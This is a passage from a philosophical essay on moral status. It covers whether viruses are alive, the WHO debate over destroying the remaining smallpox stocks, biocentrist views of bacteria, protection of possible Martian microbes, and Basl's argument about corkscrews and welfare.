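The French biologist Patrick Forterre thinks critics apply the metabolic test to the wrong object. On his view, judging a virus by its virion, the particle that spreads between cells, is like judging a plant by its seed. Koh and Ling summarise his proposal as saying that a virus is an assembly of organs that turns the cell it infects into a viral organism. Forterre calls the infected cell a "virocell". It easily passes the test because it takes in nutrients and builds complicated things. The virologist Racaniello, in *Are Viruses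 Alive?*, similarly describes a virus as an organism with two phases, an infected cell that is "certainly living" and a particle that is not.

An obvious objection is that the metabolism still belongs to the cell, since the host's genes encode nearly all the enzymes that run it, and taking over a cell does not make it the virus's body. Forterre can answer that in some infections the virus breaks up the host's DNA, leaving only the virus's genome working. But that answer does not cover the many viruses that insert their genes into a bacterium's chromosome and stay inactive while the bacterium divides normally for generations. Forterre calls cells where both programs run together "ribovirocells", but the name does not settle whether such a cell is the virus's organism or the host's.

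Koh and Ling take the proposal further than most biologists would, reasoning that if a virus is alive because it converts a cell, a computer virus is alive because it converts a computer. One could accept this or treat it as a reason to doubt the premise. In either case, Forterre's view implies that a frozen vial of smallpox virions contains nothing currently living, because the living form of a virus is the infected cell. This is so even though Forterre is a leading defender of the idea that viruses are alive.

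### Obelisks and Sukunaarchaeum

Two recent discoveries make it harder to draw the line at either metabolism or cells. The first came in 2024, when Ivan Zheludev, Andrew Fire and colleagues described "obelisks", circles of RNA about a thousand bases long that fold into rods. They found nearly 30,000 kinds by searching existing databases of genetic sequences, many of them from bacteria in the human mouth and gut. Obelisks resemble viroids, the bare RNA circles that infect plants, but unlike viroids they encode at least one protein, whose function the team did not know. The team identified one host, the mouth bacterium *Streptococcus sanguinis*, which grew normally in the laboratory without its obelisk. It was still unknown how obelisks pass between cells and whether they harm their hosts.

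Ryo Harada, Takuro Nakayama and colleagues described Sukunaarchaeum in a preprint posted in May 2025. While sequencing DNA from a species of marine plankton and the microbes that live with it, they assembled a genome of only 238,000 base pairs. The genome belongs to an archaeon, a member of one of the two main groups of cells without a nucleus, and is less than half the size of the smallest archaeal genome known until then. Nearly all of its recognisable genes are for copying DNA and making RNA and proteins. The team found almost no genes for metabolism, so the cell presumably takes what it needs from a host. They worked from DNA alone, without seeing or growing the cell, and some genes of unknown function may be involved in metabolism.

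Some bacteria that live inside insects have even smaller genomes, but they keep genes for making nutrients that the insect needs. Sukunaarchaeum seems to make little except more of itself, which is how viruses are usually described, but unlike them it has genes for its own ribosomes. Anyone who denies that viruses are alive because they cannot feed themselves should also doubt that Sukunaarchaeum is. Counting it as alive because it has ribosomes abandons the metabolic test, and a defender of that view would need to explain why building its own proteins matters so much when the cell must import nearly everything it builds them from.

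### Who holds smallpox, and why it still exists

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). Vaccination ended its spread, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly declared it eradicated. By the mid-1980s the World Health Organization (WHO) had gathered the known samples in two places. Today the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta holds one collection, and VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory at Koltsovo in Siberia, holds the other.

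WHO first planned to destroy both remaining stocks in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, but that date passed. In 1994 a ten-member WHO committee agreed unanimously that the danger of an accident or of biological warfare outweighed the value of research, as Kreeger reported in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*. The World Health Assembly resolved in 1996 that the stocks should be destroyed. In 1999 it allowed a delay until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000), and in 2002 it extended the delay with no fixed end, on condition that the research be "time-limited". In 2011 it reaffirmed that the virus should be destroyed and again set no date.

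In its most recent decision, in 2024, the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for research, and it plans to review the matter in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO teams inspected the Russian laboratory in November 2025 and the American one in April and May 2026, according to WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports*. As of late 2026, both laboratories still hold their stocks, and nobody has set a date for destroying them.

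Everyone in this debate speaks of "live" virus, but they have not needed to settle whether viruses are alive. Asher explains that the frozen samples count as live because they would be infectious if thawed correctly. A biologist who thinks no virus is ever alive can therefore vote to keep live variola without contradiction.

### Research, accidents and synthesis

The main argument for keeping the stocks is that some medical research needs them. In September 2018 most members of WHO's advisory committee thought live virus was still needed to develop new drugs. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), they particularly wanted a second antiviral that worked differently from tecovirimat, the first drug approved for smallpox. Most thought that developing safer vaccines no longer required live virus beyond the studies already approved, and the committee was divided about diagnostic tests.

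The United States now stockpiles such a drug, brincidofovir. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) nonetheless concludes that some research with live variola remains essential "for the foreseeable future". One reason is that newer, safer smallpox vaccines do not leave the skin sore that shows an older vaccine has worked, so researchers need other evidence of protection, such as a test of whether antibodies from vaccinated people stop variola itself. Another is that drugs need testing against many strains, in case some resist them.

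Critics can fairly complain that one research need replaces another, and that research meant to be time-limited has no end in sight. Asher notes that a 2010 review for WHO concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. The disagreement is about which experiments would save human lives, and the answer would be the same if everyone agreed that viruses were lifeless.

The main arguments for destroying the remaining stocks are the risks of accident and misuse. In 1978, after smallpox had stopped spreading naturally, Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, died of the disease in an outbreak that investigators linked to a laboratory in the same building. The People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing that calls for final destruction, points out that inspectors keep suggesting improvements at both repositories. WHO considers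 both to meet international standards.

In 2014 workers at an American government facility found sixteen forgotten vials, some labelled variola. Six contained the virus, and WHO says all six were viable. The find alarmed people on both sides of the debate. It shows that laboratories lose track of dangerous things, which is a reason to have fewer of them. It also shows that other samples may exist, which is a reason to keep whatever might help doctors respond to an outbreak. Again, it makes no difference whether variola is alive, since a store of nerve gas would raise the same worries.

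The possibility of synthesizing variola weakens both the case for destroying the remaining stocks and the case for keeping them. A Canadian team built horsepox, a close relative of variola, from pieces of DNA and published the method in 2018. Laboratories have published variola's genome too, so somebody could presumably make variola the same way. WHO forbids anyone to attempt it and allows no laboratory outside the two repositories to hold more than 20% of variola's DNA. The National Academies conclude that destroying every existing sample would no longer guarantee that smallpox could not return. Destroying the stocks would therefore improve safety less, and keeping them is less necessary because scientists who urgently needed the virus could remake it if governments let them.

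### Rourke's library

Michelle Rourke, an Australian legal scholar, argued on the website of Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute that international law may favour conservation. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity commits its parties to conserve genetic resources, and it covers all genes except human ones, even those of things people dislike. The two repositories hold more than 500 vials of varied strains. Rourke compares this collection to a library, which nobody could justify burning, and she sees little legal justification for destroying the vials.

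The argument from the Convention probably does not depend on whether viruses are alive. A lawyer could try to exclude them because the Convention defines biological diversity as variability among living organisms, but it also defines genetic material as material of "plant, animal, microbial or other origin" that contains units of heredity, and variola's DNA seems to fit that definition. A more serious difficulty is that the United States, which holds one of the two collections, never ratified the Convention and so is not bound by it.

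Rourke does not claim that viruses have intrinsic value, which she thinks is difficult to defend. She thinks it is much easier to argue that they are useful to people, including future people. But if the vials matter for the information they hold, a record of their genetic sequences may be enough. Both laboratories have been working through the strains they had not yet sequenced, and there is a precedent for destroying samples afterwards. The vials from 2014 included a previously unknown strain, which scientists sequenced before destroying every sample in front of witnesses. Rourke can reply that a sequence does not capture everything, because researchers may need the working virus to learn what its genes do. This reply extends the research argument to discoveries nobody can yet describe.

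### Is deliberate extinction a wrong in itself?

Some people feel that wiping out a species on purpose is wrong, whatever the species does to us. The British science writer Bernard Dixon raised the question about smallpox in 1976, when eradication was close. Two years later the American biologist David Ehrenfeld argued that anything that has long existed in nature has a claim to go on existing for that reason, and he thought it a mistake to require species to be useful. Holmes Rolston, who found integrity in cave crystals, calls the extinction of a species a kind of "superkilling", because it ends a whole line of descent as well as its members. Ecocentrists address whether a line of descent can have moral status.

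This argument depends only on a lineage having lasted and changed, so it applies to variola whether or not viruses are alive. It also applies to obelisks, and might one day apply to a family of self-copying crystals. A defender who wants to protect viruses but not these would have to require life as well, and say which definition of life is meant.

It is also unclear what destroying the vials would end. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. If the wrong lies in stopping an evolving lineage, vaccinators had already stopped this one, and keeping samples frozen does not restart it. Destroying the samples would prevent anyone from restarting the lineage from them, but the virus could still be reconstructed from its published genomes. If a virus goes extinct only when the last copy of its genetic information is lost, destroying the samples would not make variola extinct.

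Ehrenfeld's principle implies that there was something to regret even about eradicating smallpox. I don't think this quite refutes the principle, though many people will, because a small reason to preserve the virus can exist and still be outweighed by a very large one, such as saving millions of lives. But a reason that small does little to protect the remaining vials. It could tip the decision only if considerations of research, safety and law were almost exactly balanced.

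### What biocentrists should think

Biocentrists have mostly set viruses aside, though they should be the first to defend duties to individual viruses, if there are any. Wienhues (2022), in *Looking through the microscope*, observes that biocentrists generally grant bacteria moral standing but have given even less attention to viruses, perhaps because viruses fall in a grey area of definitions of life. The paper discusses three difficulties that microbes raise for biocentrism. To keep to that subject, Wienhues assumes that people do not usually ascribe moral standing to viruses as living things, but she adds that her conclusions would also hold on a more inclusive view.

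That is reasonable for one paper, but biocentrism as a whole needs a reason. Doubt about whether something is alive cannot show that it has no moral status. At most, it justifies giving the thing less weight or suspending judgement.

Whether biocentrists have a better reason depends on why they think life matters. Goodpaster makes being alive the test, so for him the answer depends on the disputed definition of life. Paul Taylor's test is more specific, because he regards each organism as a "teleological centre of life", meaning that its activities aim at its own survival and flourishing, whether or not it is aware of anything. A virion has no activities, which seems to exclude it. A dormant spore has none either, but it has the equipment to restart by itself when conditions improve, whereas a virion needs a cell. The virocell is harder for Taylor to dismiss, because it is active and its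 activity has a clear direction. It would be an odd sort of centre, though, since the same cell's activities recently aimed at the host's good and the cell may still be resisting the virus.

Biocentrists who adopt an etiological account of ends will find it hardest to exclude viruses. Variola has proteins that natural selection preserved because they block human immune defences. On this account, blocking those defences is one of variola's ends, as sealing a wound is one of an oak's, whether or not the virus is alive.

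These biocentrists' best reply is that something can have an end without having a good. A heart evolved to pump blood, but a failing heart is bad for the animal, and nobody thinks the heart itself is a moral patient. Perhaps a virion is likewise a part, or a vehicle for genes, with no welfare of its own. This is plausible, though Forterre would say that the organism it is part of is the virocell. Biocentrists must also explain why a bacterium living inside an insect is a whole organism and not a part, since it depends on its host almost as heavily. I suspect that biocentrists can exclude virions on principle but have no equally good ground for excluding viruses in their active phase.

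Including viruses among the things with moral status would change little about smallpox. Taylor accepts a principle of self-defence that lets people destroy dangerous organisms when they have no reasonable alternative. This plainly covers treating an infected patient. It less obviously covers destroying vials in a guarded freezer, since keeping them there is an alternative. But keeping the samples frozen would not fulfil any duty a biocentrist felt to variola, because if anything is good for the virus, it is infecting people and spreading, which nobody proposes to allow.

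## Bacteria, on Earth and possibly on Mars

Nobody disputes that bacteria are alive. A bacterium feeds, makes its own parts, repairs its DNA and divides. It has no nervous system, and almost nobody thinks it feels anything, although the psychologist Arthur Reber argues that every cell has a minimal kind of sentience. Bacteria are therefore a clearer test case than viruses for biocentrism, the view that being alive is enough for moral status, even without feeling.

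### From reverence for life to goal-directed organisms

The best-known early argument for respecting all life comes from the theologian and doctor Albert Schweitzer. In *The Ethic of Reverence for Life*, an extract from his 1923 book *Civilization and Ethics*, he starts from the will to live that people find in themselves, which yearns for more life and dreads destruction. He holds that the same will is present in everything alive, whether or not it can express itself, and concludes that people owe all of it the reverence they show their own will to live. He writes that a truly ethical man does not ask how much a creature can feel, and lifts a stranded worm off the pavement. Schweitzer also says that a farmer who has mown a thousand flowers to feed his cows should not knock the head off one more for fun on the way home.

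But Schweitzer describes the will to live largely in terms of feelings, with pleasure as its exaltation and pain as an injury to it. Someone who finds these feelings in himself has good grounds to expect them in a dog and hardly any to expect them in a bacterium. If "will" means only a tendency to keep going, bacteria have it, but then the argument no longer includes the inner experience that made reverence seem fitting. Schweitzer's ethical man also refuses to shatter an ice crystal that sparkles in the sun, so his reverence seems to be a general gentleness that extends beyond living things.

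Kenneth Goodpaster's 1978 paper, which made being alive the test of moral status, relies less on inner experience. Plants need water and light and can heal themselves, so people can benefit or harm them, and Goodpaster saw no reason why moral status should also require sentience. He suggested that the ability to feel evolved because it helps animals notice and avoid threats to their lives. If so, feeling may be subordinate to life. He did not present this as a proof, and it is weak even as a suggestion. Parental love presumably evolved because loved children survived more often, but that doesn't show that love matters only as a means to having descendants.

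Paul Taylor makes the fullest argument in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981). His theory combines an attitude of respect for nature, beliefs about the living world that make this attitude fitting, and rules of conduct. One of these beliefs is that each organism is a teleological centre of life, with activities directed at its own good. The gut bacterium *E. coli* fits this description well. It swims in a short straight run, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. If it meets more sugar than it did a few seconds earlier, it tumbles less often, and so it drifts towards food. An observer can say that sugar is good for the cell and disinfectant bad for it without imagining what being a bacterium is like.

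Taylor knew that this was not enough, since someone can accept that disinfectant harms the cell but deny that the harm matters. His other beliefs are meant to show that it does. According to Ned Hettinger's course notes, *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, Taylor stresses that humans arrived late, share an origin with other organisms and depend on them. He also argues that claims of human superiority judge other species by human standards. For example, mathematics seems more valuable than climbing trees only to a creature whose life goes better with mathematics. Taylor thinks that people who see the world this way will regard all organisms, including themselves, as having equal inherent worth.

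This is a good argument against human privilege, but it does not by itself show that bacteria have moral status. A sentientist can accept all its claims about common ancestry and dependence and still say that monkeys and mathematicians matter because both can suffer. Drawing the line at feeling need not favor humans. Some critics also call Taylor's own criterion just as arbitrary as the ones he rejects.

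Kawall (2003), in *Reverence for Life as a Viable Environmental Virtue*, looks for support in ordinary reactions. Most people think a walker who sees an insect on the pavement should shift a step slightly to spare it, even if they believe that insects feel nothing, and many react the same way to a small plant. These reactions suggest that people care a little about life as such, but the reactions fade at the size of a bacterium, and nobody hesitates to kill bacteria by wiping a table. Wienhues replies that moral intuitions are unreliable about things too small to see. That is fair, but if intuitions fail at that scale, the biocentrist cannot extend the verdict about the insect to bacteria either.

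### Welfare or only health

The usual sentientist objection is that nothing matters to a bacterium, so nobody can wrong it by harming it. Biocentrists reply that something can be in a creature's interest even if the creature does not want it. The American philosopher Gary Varner gives the example of a cat that longs to go outside but is better off indoors, away from cars and fleas. But the cat would feel the fleas, so keeping it indoors can improve its later experiences. A bacterium has no experiences, so the example helps biocentrists less than it seems to.

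Dussault (2018), in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, presses a deeper version of the objection, from the philosopher Wayne Sumner. Welfare, in Sumner's account, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A person may develop every talent, take pride in that at the end of life, and still wish they had had more fun. So a person can be an excellent specimen without being well off. Sumner thinks that biocentrists who describe an organism's good in terms of its natural functions have described only what makes it an excellent specimen.

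Dussault supports this with the honeybee. The function of a bee's sting is to protect the hive, and the bee typically dies after using it. A bee with a defective sting would be a poorer specimen, but it would live longer and probably suffer less. Similarly, a salmon that lost its ability to find its home river would escape the decline that kills most salmon after they spawn. So these animals' welfare does not consist in their parts doing what they evolved to do, and it would be odd if the welfare of organisms that feel nothing did.

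Dussault nevertheless wants to keep the moral status of such organisms open, so he gives up the word "welfare" and talks about health instead. He proposes that when people say nutrients are good for a plant, they mean that nutrients promote its health, which is the normal functioning of its parts. A bacterium whose membrane has stopped pumping salts properly is in poor health, much as a bee with a useless sting is. Since a bacterium's health can improve or decline, others can benefit or harm it, and Dussault thinks this may be enough to make it a candidate for moral status.

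Dussault leaves two objections partly open. The first is that some philosophers of medicine define health in terms of welfare, which would undo his distinction between the two. He replies, plausibly, that biologists ascribe diseases to plants without supposing that plants have welfare. The second is that moral status requires welfare and health is no substitute, and Dussault admits that he has no full reply. One of his own examples strengthens this objection. He imagines someone who wants no children and has a disease whose only effect is sterility. This person is less healthy but better off, and most people would see no reason to cure them except their own wishes. If health has no independent weight in a being that has both health and welfare, it is hard to see why it should have weight in a being that has only health. A biocentrist could say that health still counts here and the patient's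 wishes outweigh it, but would need a case in which health alone clearly makes a moral difference.

Bacteria have their own version of the bee's sting. Some strains of *E. coli* release a toxin by bursting, which kills the cell and nearby rivals but spares relatives that are immune to the toxin. On an etiological account, the burst fulfils a function, so it is part of the cell's healthy working. On Taylor's account, the cell is striving to preserve itself, so the burst looks like a disaster. With a bee, we can at least ask which outcome involves less suffering, but with a bacterium we have no further basis for deciding between the accounts. This suggests that the good in question may belong to the strain as much as to the cell.

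### Thirty-eight trillion bacteria

The first of Wienhues's three challenges is to say how much bacteria count if they have moral status. In 2016 the biologists Ron Sender, Shai Fuchs and Ron Milo estimated that the body of a typical 70-kilogram man holds about 38 trillion bacteria, slightly more than its number of human cells. If each counted a billionth as much as a person, they would count as much as 38,000 people, and a course of antibiotics that killed only one in ten thousand of them would be as bad as killing nearly four people.

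Choosing a smaller fraction only postpones the problem. Biologists estimate that the Earth holds very roughly 10³⁰ bacteria and similar microbes. For them to count for less in total than the world's eight billion people, each would have to count for less than about a hundred-billion-billionth of a person. The only way to arrive at such a figure is to work backwards from the answer one wants. Taylor's view that all living things have equal worth has the worst result if worth adds up, because the bacteria in one spoonful of yoghurt would outweigh the people of a city.

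Biocentrists have three main responses, and the most popular is to rank interests. The British philosopher Robin Attfield holds that bacteria may have moral status and yet "almost infinitesimal moral significance", so that even huge numbers of them do not outweigh sentient beings. Varner gives a more formal ranking, in which the death of a being with desires is generally worse than the death of one without. He also puts a person's ground projects, the long-term plans that make up an identity, before lesser desires. Wienhues objects that if microbes count for so little, their status may make no practical difference, and biocentrism becomes very similar to sentientism. Kawall reports a related objection from the philosopher Nicholas Agar that if beings with ground projects always come first, even a friend's wish for games-console parts comes before the needs of horseshoe crabs.

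This drawback seems acceptable for bacteria, since most people would welcome a theory that always puts treating a child's sore throat before the survival of the streptococci that cause it. A ranked view still differs from sentientism when no sentient being has anything at stake. Such situations are rare on Earth but might be common on other planets.

A second way out is to deny that moral significance can be added across kinds of organism. Wienhues argues that the moral significance of different kinds is incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them as higher, lower or equal. On this view, a wolf's complex mind gives people reasons to treat it in certain ways that do not apply to bacteria, but it makes no sense to ask how many bacteria equal a wolf. The philosopher John Nolt reaches a partly similar conclusion about total welfare. He thinks the welfare of living things and the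 welfare of experience differ in kind, so no number of bacteria can have more welfare than a healthy human. However, he thinks some very large number of bacteria has welfare that is not less than a human's, because the two cannot be compared.

On Nolt's version, if the bacteria in one patient are numerous enough, a doctor can say that killing them to save the patient does not make things worse overall, but not that it makes things better. Wienhues avoids this problem because she does not think people should decide by comparing totals. But her view leaves it largely unclear how strong a reason a bacterium ever gives anyone, and she concedes that she is questioning the point of measuring significance rather than solving the problem. Each case then depends on the particular relationship and interests at stake, and in nearly every case involving bacteria these favour the humans.

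Kawall offers a third view, which treats reverence for life as one virtue among many. Just as honesty does not require people to tell as many truths as possible, reverence for life does not require them to save as many organisms as possible. He imagines someone pestered by flies every night for a hundred nights. No single swat violates a duty, but a person who swats every time seems to lack something. Kawall asks, "Shouldn't the flies win at least sometimes?" His view explains why killing for no reason is objectionable and washing, which kills bacteria, is not, and it does so better than adding up the value of the lives lost.

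However, the theory gives no rule for hard cases. Kawall tells readers to look to people who plainly have the virtue, such as Schweitzer and many Jains and Buddhists, but these people may disagree about microbes. Some Jain monks and nuns cover their mouths to avoid harming tiny living things, whereas Schweitzer, as Wienhues notes, took it for granted that doctors must kill bacteria to save lives. It is also unclear what it would mean to let the bacteria win sometimes. Wienhues suggests being aware of them and not harming them when there is a simple alternative. At Yellowstone's hot springs, visitors can do this by walking round the coloured mats that microbes form, but in a kitchen it would change little about what people do.

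### Germs, self-defence and individuals

Wienhues's second challenge is to explain why people may kill the bacteria that make them ill. Taylor and most other biocentrists appeal to self-defence. Hettinger's summary of the rules, *Priority Principles (and Duties) of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism*, adds that people must first try to avoid the conflict and then use the least harmful method. Wienhues thinks the comparison with a human attacker fits badly. A traveller can avoid tigers, but nobody can avoid germs, and even washing, the ordinary precaution, kills them. Bacteria cannot be to blame for anything. Antibiotics also kill many harmless bacteria, whereas people who defend themselves against an attacker rarely hurt bystanders. She concludes that biocentrists need a justification that starts from what people and microbes are like, not that treating infections is wrong.

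Agar objects, as Kawall also reports, that a cholera patient may take antibiotics in self-defence, but a doctor who flies in to treat strangers is not under attack. If all species are equal and people should not interfere with other organisms, the doctor seems to be siding with a few humans against billions of equals. A fairly easy answer is that people may defend strangers against human attackers too, and James Sterba, another biocentrist, words his principle to cover the defence of others. Kawall raises the harder problem that when a cat has an infection, Sterba's principles permit a vet to defend the cat but would equally permit someone to defend the bacteria. Only a theory that gives extra weight to something the cat has and the bacteria lack, such as sentience, can imply that the vet is right.

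The third challenge is that microbes may undermine the idea of an individual, on which most biocentrism depends. Bacteria divide constantly, so it is hard to say whether a cell that splits has died, survived or become two. The human body is itself a community that relies on its bacteria to digest food. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell thinks an ethic that protects individual microbes is absurd, since people following it "could not even move or sit down in a chair". He argues for protecting communities and species of microbes instead.

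Wienhues points out that the impossibility of sparing bacteria does not show that they lack moral status, because people may be unable to avoid harming something that matters. Goodpaster had already distinguished consideration that people can act on from consideration that only regulates their outlook. In his words, respect for living things calls for "sensitivity and awareness, not for suicide". Wienhues also points out that a concept can be morally important without being sharply defined, and that bacteria need not be individuals in the strictest sense to be owed something.

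Her most practical proposal is that biocentrists use the theory only to ask how much land, water and other natural resources humans may fairly take from all other organisms together. They could answer that without counting bacteria or weighing a microbe against a patient. But bacteria probably wouldn't affect the answer much, because they thrive on farmland and in sewers, and a forest that people leave alone for its birds and trees will also contain plenty of them.

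### Leopard spots on Mars

Human interests nearly always outweigh those of bacteria on Earth, because bacteria are involved in everything that eats, breathes or decays. Any life on Mars would be a different case. In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover drilled into Cheyava Falls, a mudstone in an ancient river channel in Jezero crater. The rock contains organic carbon and small pale patches with dark rims, which the team called leopard spots. On Earth, microbes that consume organic matter can leave such patterns. In September 2025 NASA announced that the rock contained a potential biosignature, meaning a feature that living things may have produced but that needs more study to confirm. Space Daily's *In September 2025, NASA announced that a Perseverance sample* (2026) ranks it among the strongest such claims for Mars but notes that it is not a detection of life, because non-living chemistry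 could also explain the spots.

The case grew somewhat stronger in June 2026. Thompson (2026), in *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules*, reports that the rover's data confirm macromolecular carbon, which is carbon bound in large molecules, in the same rock formation. Gohd (2026), in *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*, quotes a figure of "hundreds of organic detections" in two mudstones. But meteorites also contain macromolecular carbon, and according to Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, scientists can settle whether life made the Martian carbon only by studying samples brought back to Earth. The core from Cheyava Falls is still on Mars. In January 2026 the US Congress passed a budget that withdrew support from the existing programme to fetch it. China plans to launch a sample-return mission around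 2028, but to a different site.

In 1976 the two Viking landers added a nutrient solution to Martian soil, and the soil gave off gas, as it would if microbes were feeding. Most scientists attribute the gas to reactive chemicals in the soil. Gilbert Levin, who designed the experiment, maintained until his death in 2021 that it had found life. The test assumed a metabolic definition of life, but it could not distinguish metabolism from other reactions that release gas.

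If microbes made the leopard spots, they died billions of years ago, and nobody can now benefit or harm them. The discovery would matter morally in an indirect way, because it would make it more likely that their descendants survive underground, where some water may still be liquid, and people could harm those descendants.

### Rules for keeping Mars clean

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmful contamination when they explore other worlds. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, sets guidelines for doing this. The guidelines are not law, but space agencies follow them. Under COSPAR's long-standing limits, an ordinary Mars lander may carry at most 300,000 heat-resistant bacterial spores on its surfaces. The limits are far stricter for missions that search for living things or enter a "special region", where microbes from Earth might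 multiply. Samples from Mars must stay sealed in a secure laboratory until scientists have sterilised them or found them safe.

Scientific American's *Astroethics and Cosmocentrism* describes such policies as a kind of biocentric ethic because they seem to give Martian microbes rights, and calls that ethic inconsistent because people on Earth wipe out dangerous microbes. But COSPAR's stated reason is mainly scientific, since a lander that carried bacteria to Mars could ruin the search for native ones. Under these rules, engineers baked the Viking landers for more than a day at over 110 °C, killing bacteria for the sake of Martian ones that may not exist. A biocentrist could also consistently protect Martian microbes while killing dangerous ones on Earth, since self-defence justifies attacking cholera but not a microbe that threatens nobody.

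COSPAR's policy covers possible life forms and their "precursors, and remnants". Suppose a rover found mineral grains that copied themselves but had no metabolism, like the crystals Cairns-Smith imagined. Biologists might argue for decades about whether the grains were alive, but explorers would have to protect them in the meantime. In this respect, the policy is better designed than one that applied only after life had been defined.

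### What people would owe a Martian microbe

Scientific rules stop protecting a microbe once scientists have learned what they want from it, which leaves open whether people would still owe it anything. In *The Moral Status of Extraterrestrial Life*, Persson (2012) applies the main theories of moral status to life elsewhere and finds that they range from very strong protection for all of it to none. Even if Martian microbes have no moral status, he argues, they could still be useful to beings that do, for example as evidence of how life begins. They could also have end value, meaning that people value them for their own sake, as they may value a painting. He concludes that both kinds of value have strong implications for how people should treat such life.

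This gives a sentientist good reason to leave a Martian microbe alone, but the microbe's safety then depends on what other beings care about. If settlers wanted its habitat more than everyone else wanted the microbe to survive, that reason would no longer be enough to protect it.

Cockell (2005) argues for firmer protection in *The value of microorganisms*, holding that microbes have intrinsic value because they have a rudimentary form of conation, or striving. Feinberg, though, would have denied that anything without beliefs has interests. In *Duties to Extraterrestrial Microscopic Organisms*, Cockell extends the ethic to other planets under the name "teloempathy", which covers any organism with interests, whether or not it is related to life on Earth. Cockell grants individual microbes a good of their own and even "rights" in theory, but because explorers will inevitably destroy many of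 them, the ethic protects them collectively in practice.

Cockell (2016), in *The Ethical Status of Microbial Life on Earth and Elsewhere*, adds that microbes can eventually evolve into complex life. This is a reason to value a microbial population, particularly the only one on a planet, but it does not show that any individual microbe matters for its own sake. Individuals do not evolve, and any given cell is very unlikely to have complex descendants in a billion years.

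Many people who use disinfectant without hesitation feel that destroying life on Mars would be terrible. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in 1980 that if Mars has life, it belongs to the Martians, even if they are only microbes. People are presumably moved in part by the possibility of what the NASA scientist Christopher McKay calls a second genesis, life that began independently of life on Earth. McKay has argued that explorers should keep any contamination reversible until they know whether Mars has such life. But rocks have travelled between the two planets, so Martian microbes might be distantly related to *E. coli*. They would then be much less rare and scientifically interesting. A biocentrist would have the same reason to spare them, but anyone who cared less about them on learning this would have been concerned with something other than life as such.

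The Conversation's *Do no harm to life on Mars* argues that human moral status trumps that of microbes and that nobody should flip a coin to choose between them. Few biocentrists would disagree, but we are unlikely to face a choice between a human life and a microbe on Mars. The human interests at stake there are more likely to be knowledge, adventure and land. Taylor allows people to harm other organisms in pursuit of such interests only if they do as little harm as possible and make amends.

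The decision will become pressing if people go to Mars. An astronaut carries about 38 trillion bacteria, more than a hundred million times the number of spores that COSPAR allows on a lander, and can't be sterilized with heat as spacecraft parts can. In its principles for crewed missions, COSPAR accepts that people cannot explore in completely closed systems, so some bacteria will escape. Most would die quickly in the cold and the ultraviolet light, but a few might reach somewhere damp. A sentientist could approve a landing once scientists had collected what they needed. A biocentrist of Cockell's kind would first want to know whether anything was living near the site, and whether it could survive the arrival of bacteria from Earth.

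## Tools, synthetic cells and digital organisms

Biocentrists say sugar is good for a bacterium, even though the bacterium feels nothing. People also say oil is good for an engine, but they usually mean it is good for whoever drives the car. Biocentrists therefore have to explain why the remark about the bacterium is literally true and the remark about the engine is not. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), the philosopher John Basl argues that they cannot, because whatever gives a mindless organism a good of its own also gives one to a corkscrew.

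### The heart, the weed and the corkscrew

Most opponents of biocentrism deny that a mindless thing can fare well or badly. According to Dunnington's review of *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, Basl rejects this approach and spends the first half of the book building the best case he can that plants and microbes have a welfare, meaning a good of their own.

On some theories of welfare, how well a life goes depends only on conscious states such as pleasure. On others, it depends on whether the world matches those states, as when people get what they want. If either kind of theory is right, a weed has no welfare. On a third kind, welfare can consist of facts that have nothing to do with consciousness. Aristotle, for example, thought that people without true friends are badly off even if they mistakenly believe they have some. Basl prefers this third kind of theory, which allows a weed to have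 welfare if someone can say which facts that welfare consists of.

Basl answers that a weed has ends, and that things go well for it to the extent that it achieves them. Basl holds that Darwin changed the explanation of where purposes in nature come from, though many people think he removed them. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but we say only that it is for pumping. Hearts exist today because pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so pumping is the heart's end. The noise is not, because silent hearts would have helped just as much. Weeds exist today because their ancestors survived and reproduced, so survival and reproduction are the weed's ends. Weedkiller frustrates both, so it is bad for the weed even if it pleases the gardener.

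Basl, quoted in Moosavi's *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, defines something as good for a mindless organism if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends. He says the organism has an end if and only if there was selection for that end among the organism's ancestors "at the level of individual organisms". Basl specifies this level to avoid asking whether the ends of an organism's parts, such as its heart, are also ends of the whole organism.

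This is an etiological account, and Basl thinks no other kind can help biocentrists. An account of ends has to explain why a heart that stops pumping has failed and not merely changed. Holm, who disagrees with Basl about where interests come from, explains how two rival accounts fall short. If a part's function is whatever such parts usually do for survival, eyes would stop being for seeing as soon as most people went blind. If its function is whatever it now tends to contribute to survival, a diseased heart has no function to fail at. Other philosophers define a part's function as its contribution to some larger system. McShane (2019) objects in *Against etiological function accounts of interests* that a tree's wood contributes both to the tree's circulation and to woodworkers' profits, and that such a definition gives no reason to favour the tree.

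Corkscrews are a problem for biocentrists. Makers gave them a spiral because spirals pull corks. People did the selecting, but Basl sees no reason why that should matter. Purpose is, if anything, more obvious in a designed thing than in an evolved one. A biocentrist who insisted on natural selection would also have to say that weeds would have no ends if God had designed them.

Biocentrists therefore face a dilemma. If they reject the etiological account, then in Basl's view they cannot explain how a mindless organism can fare well or badly, and they should stop saying that weeds do. If they accept it, they must grant that corkscrews and computers have a welfare too. Since they hold that welfare is enough for moral status, they must then say that people should consider corkscrews for their own sake. Basl accepts that weeds and corkscrews both have a welfare, and concludes that welfare does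 not confer moral status.

### The last woman and her appliances

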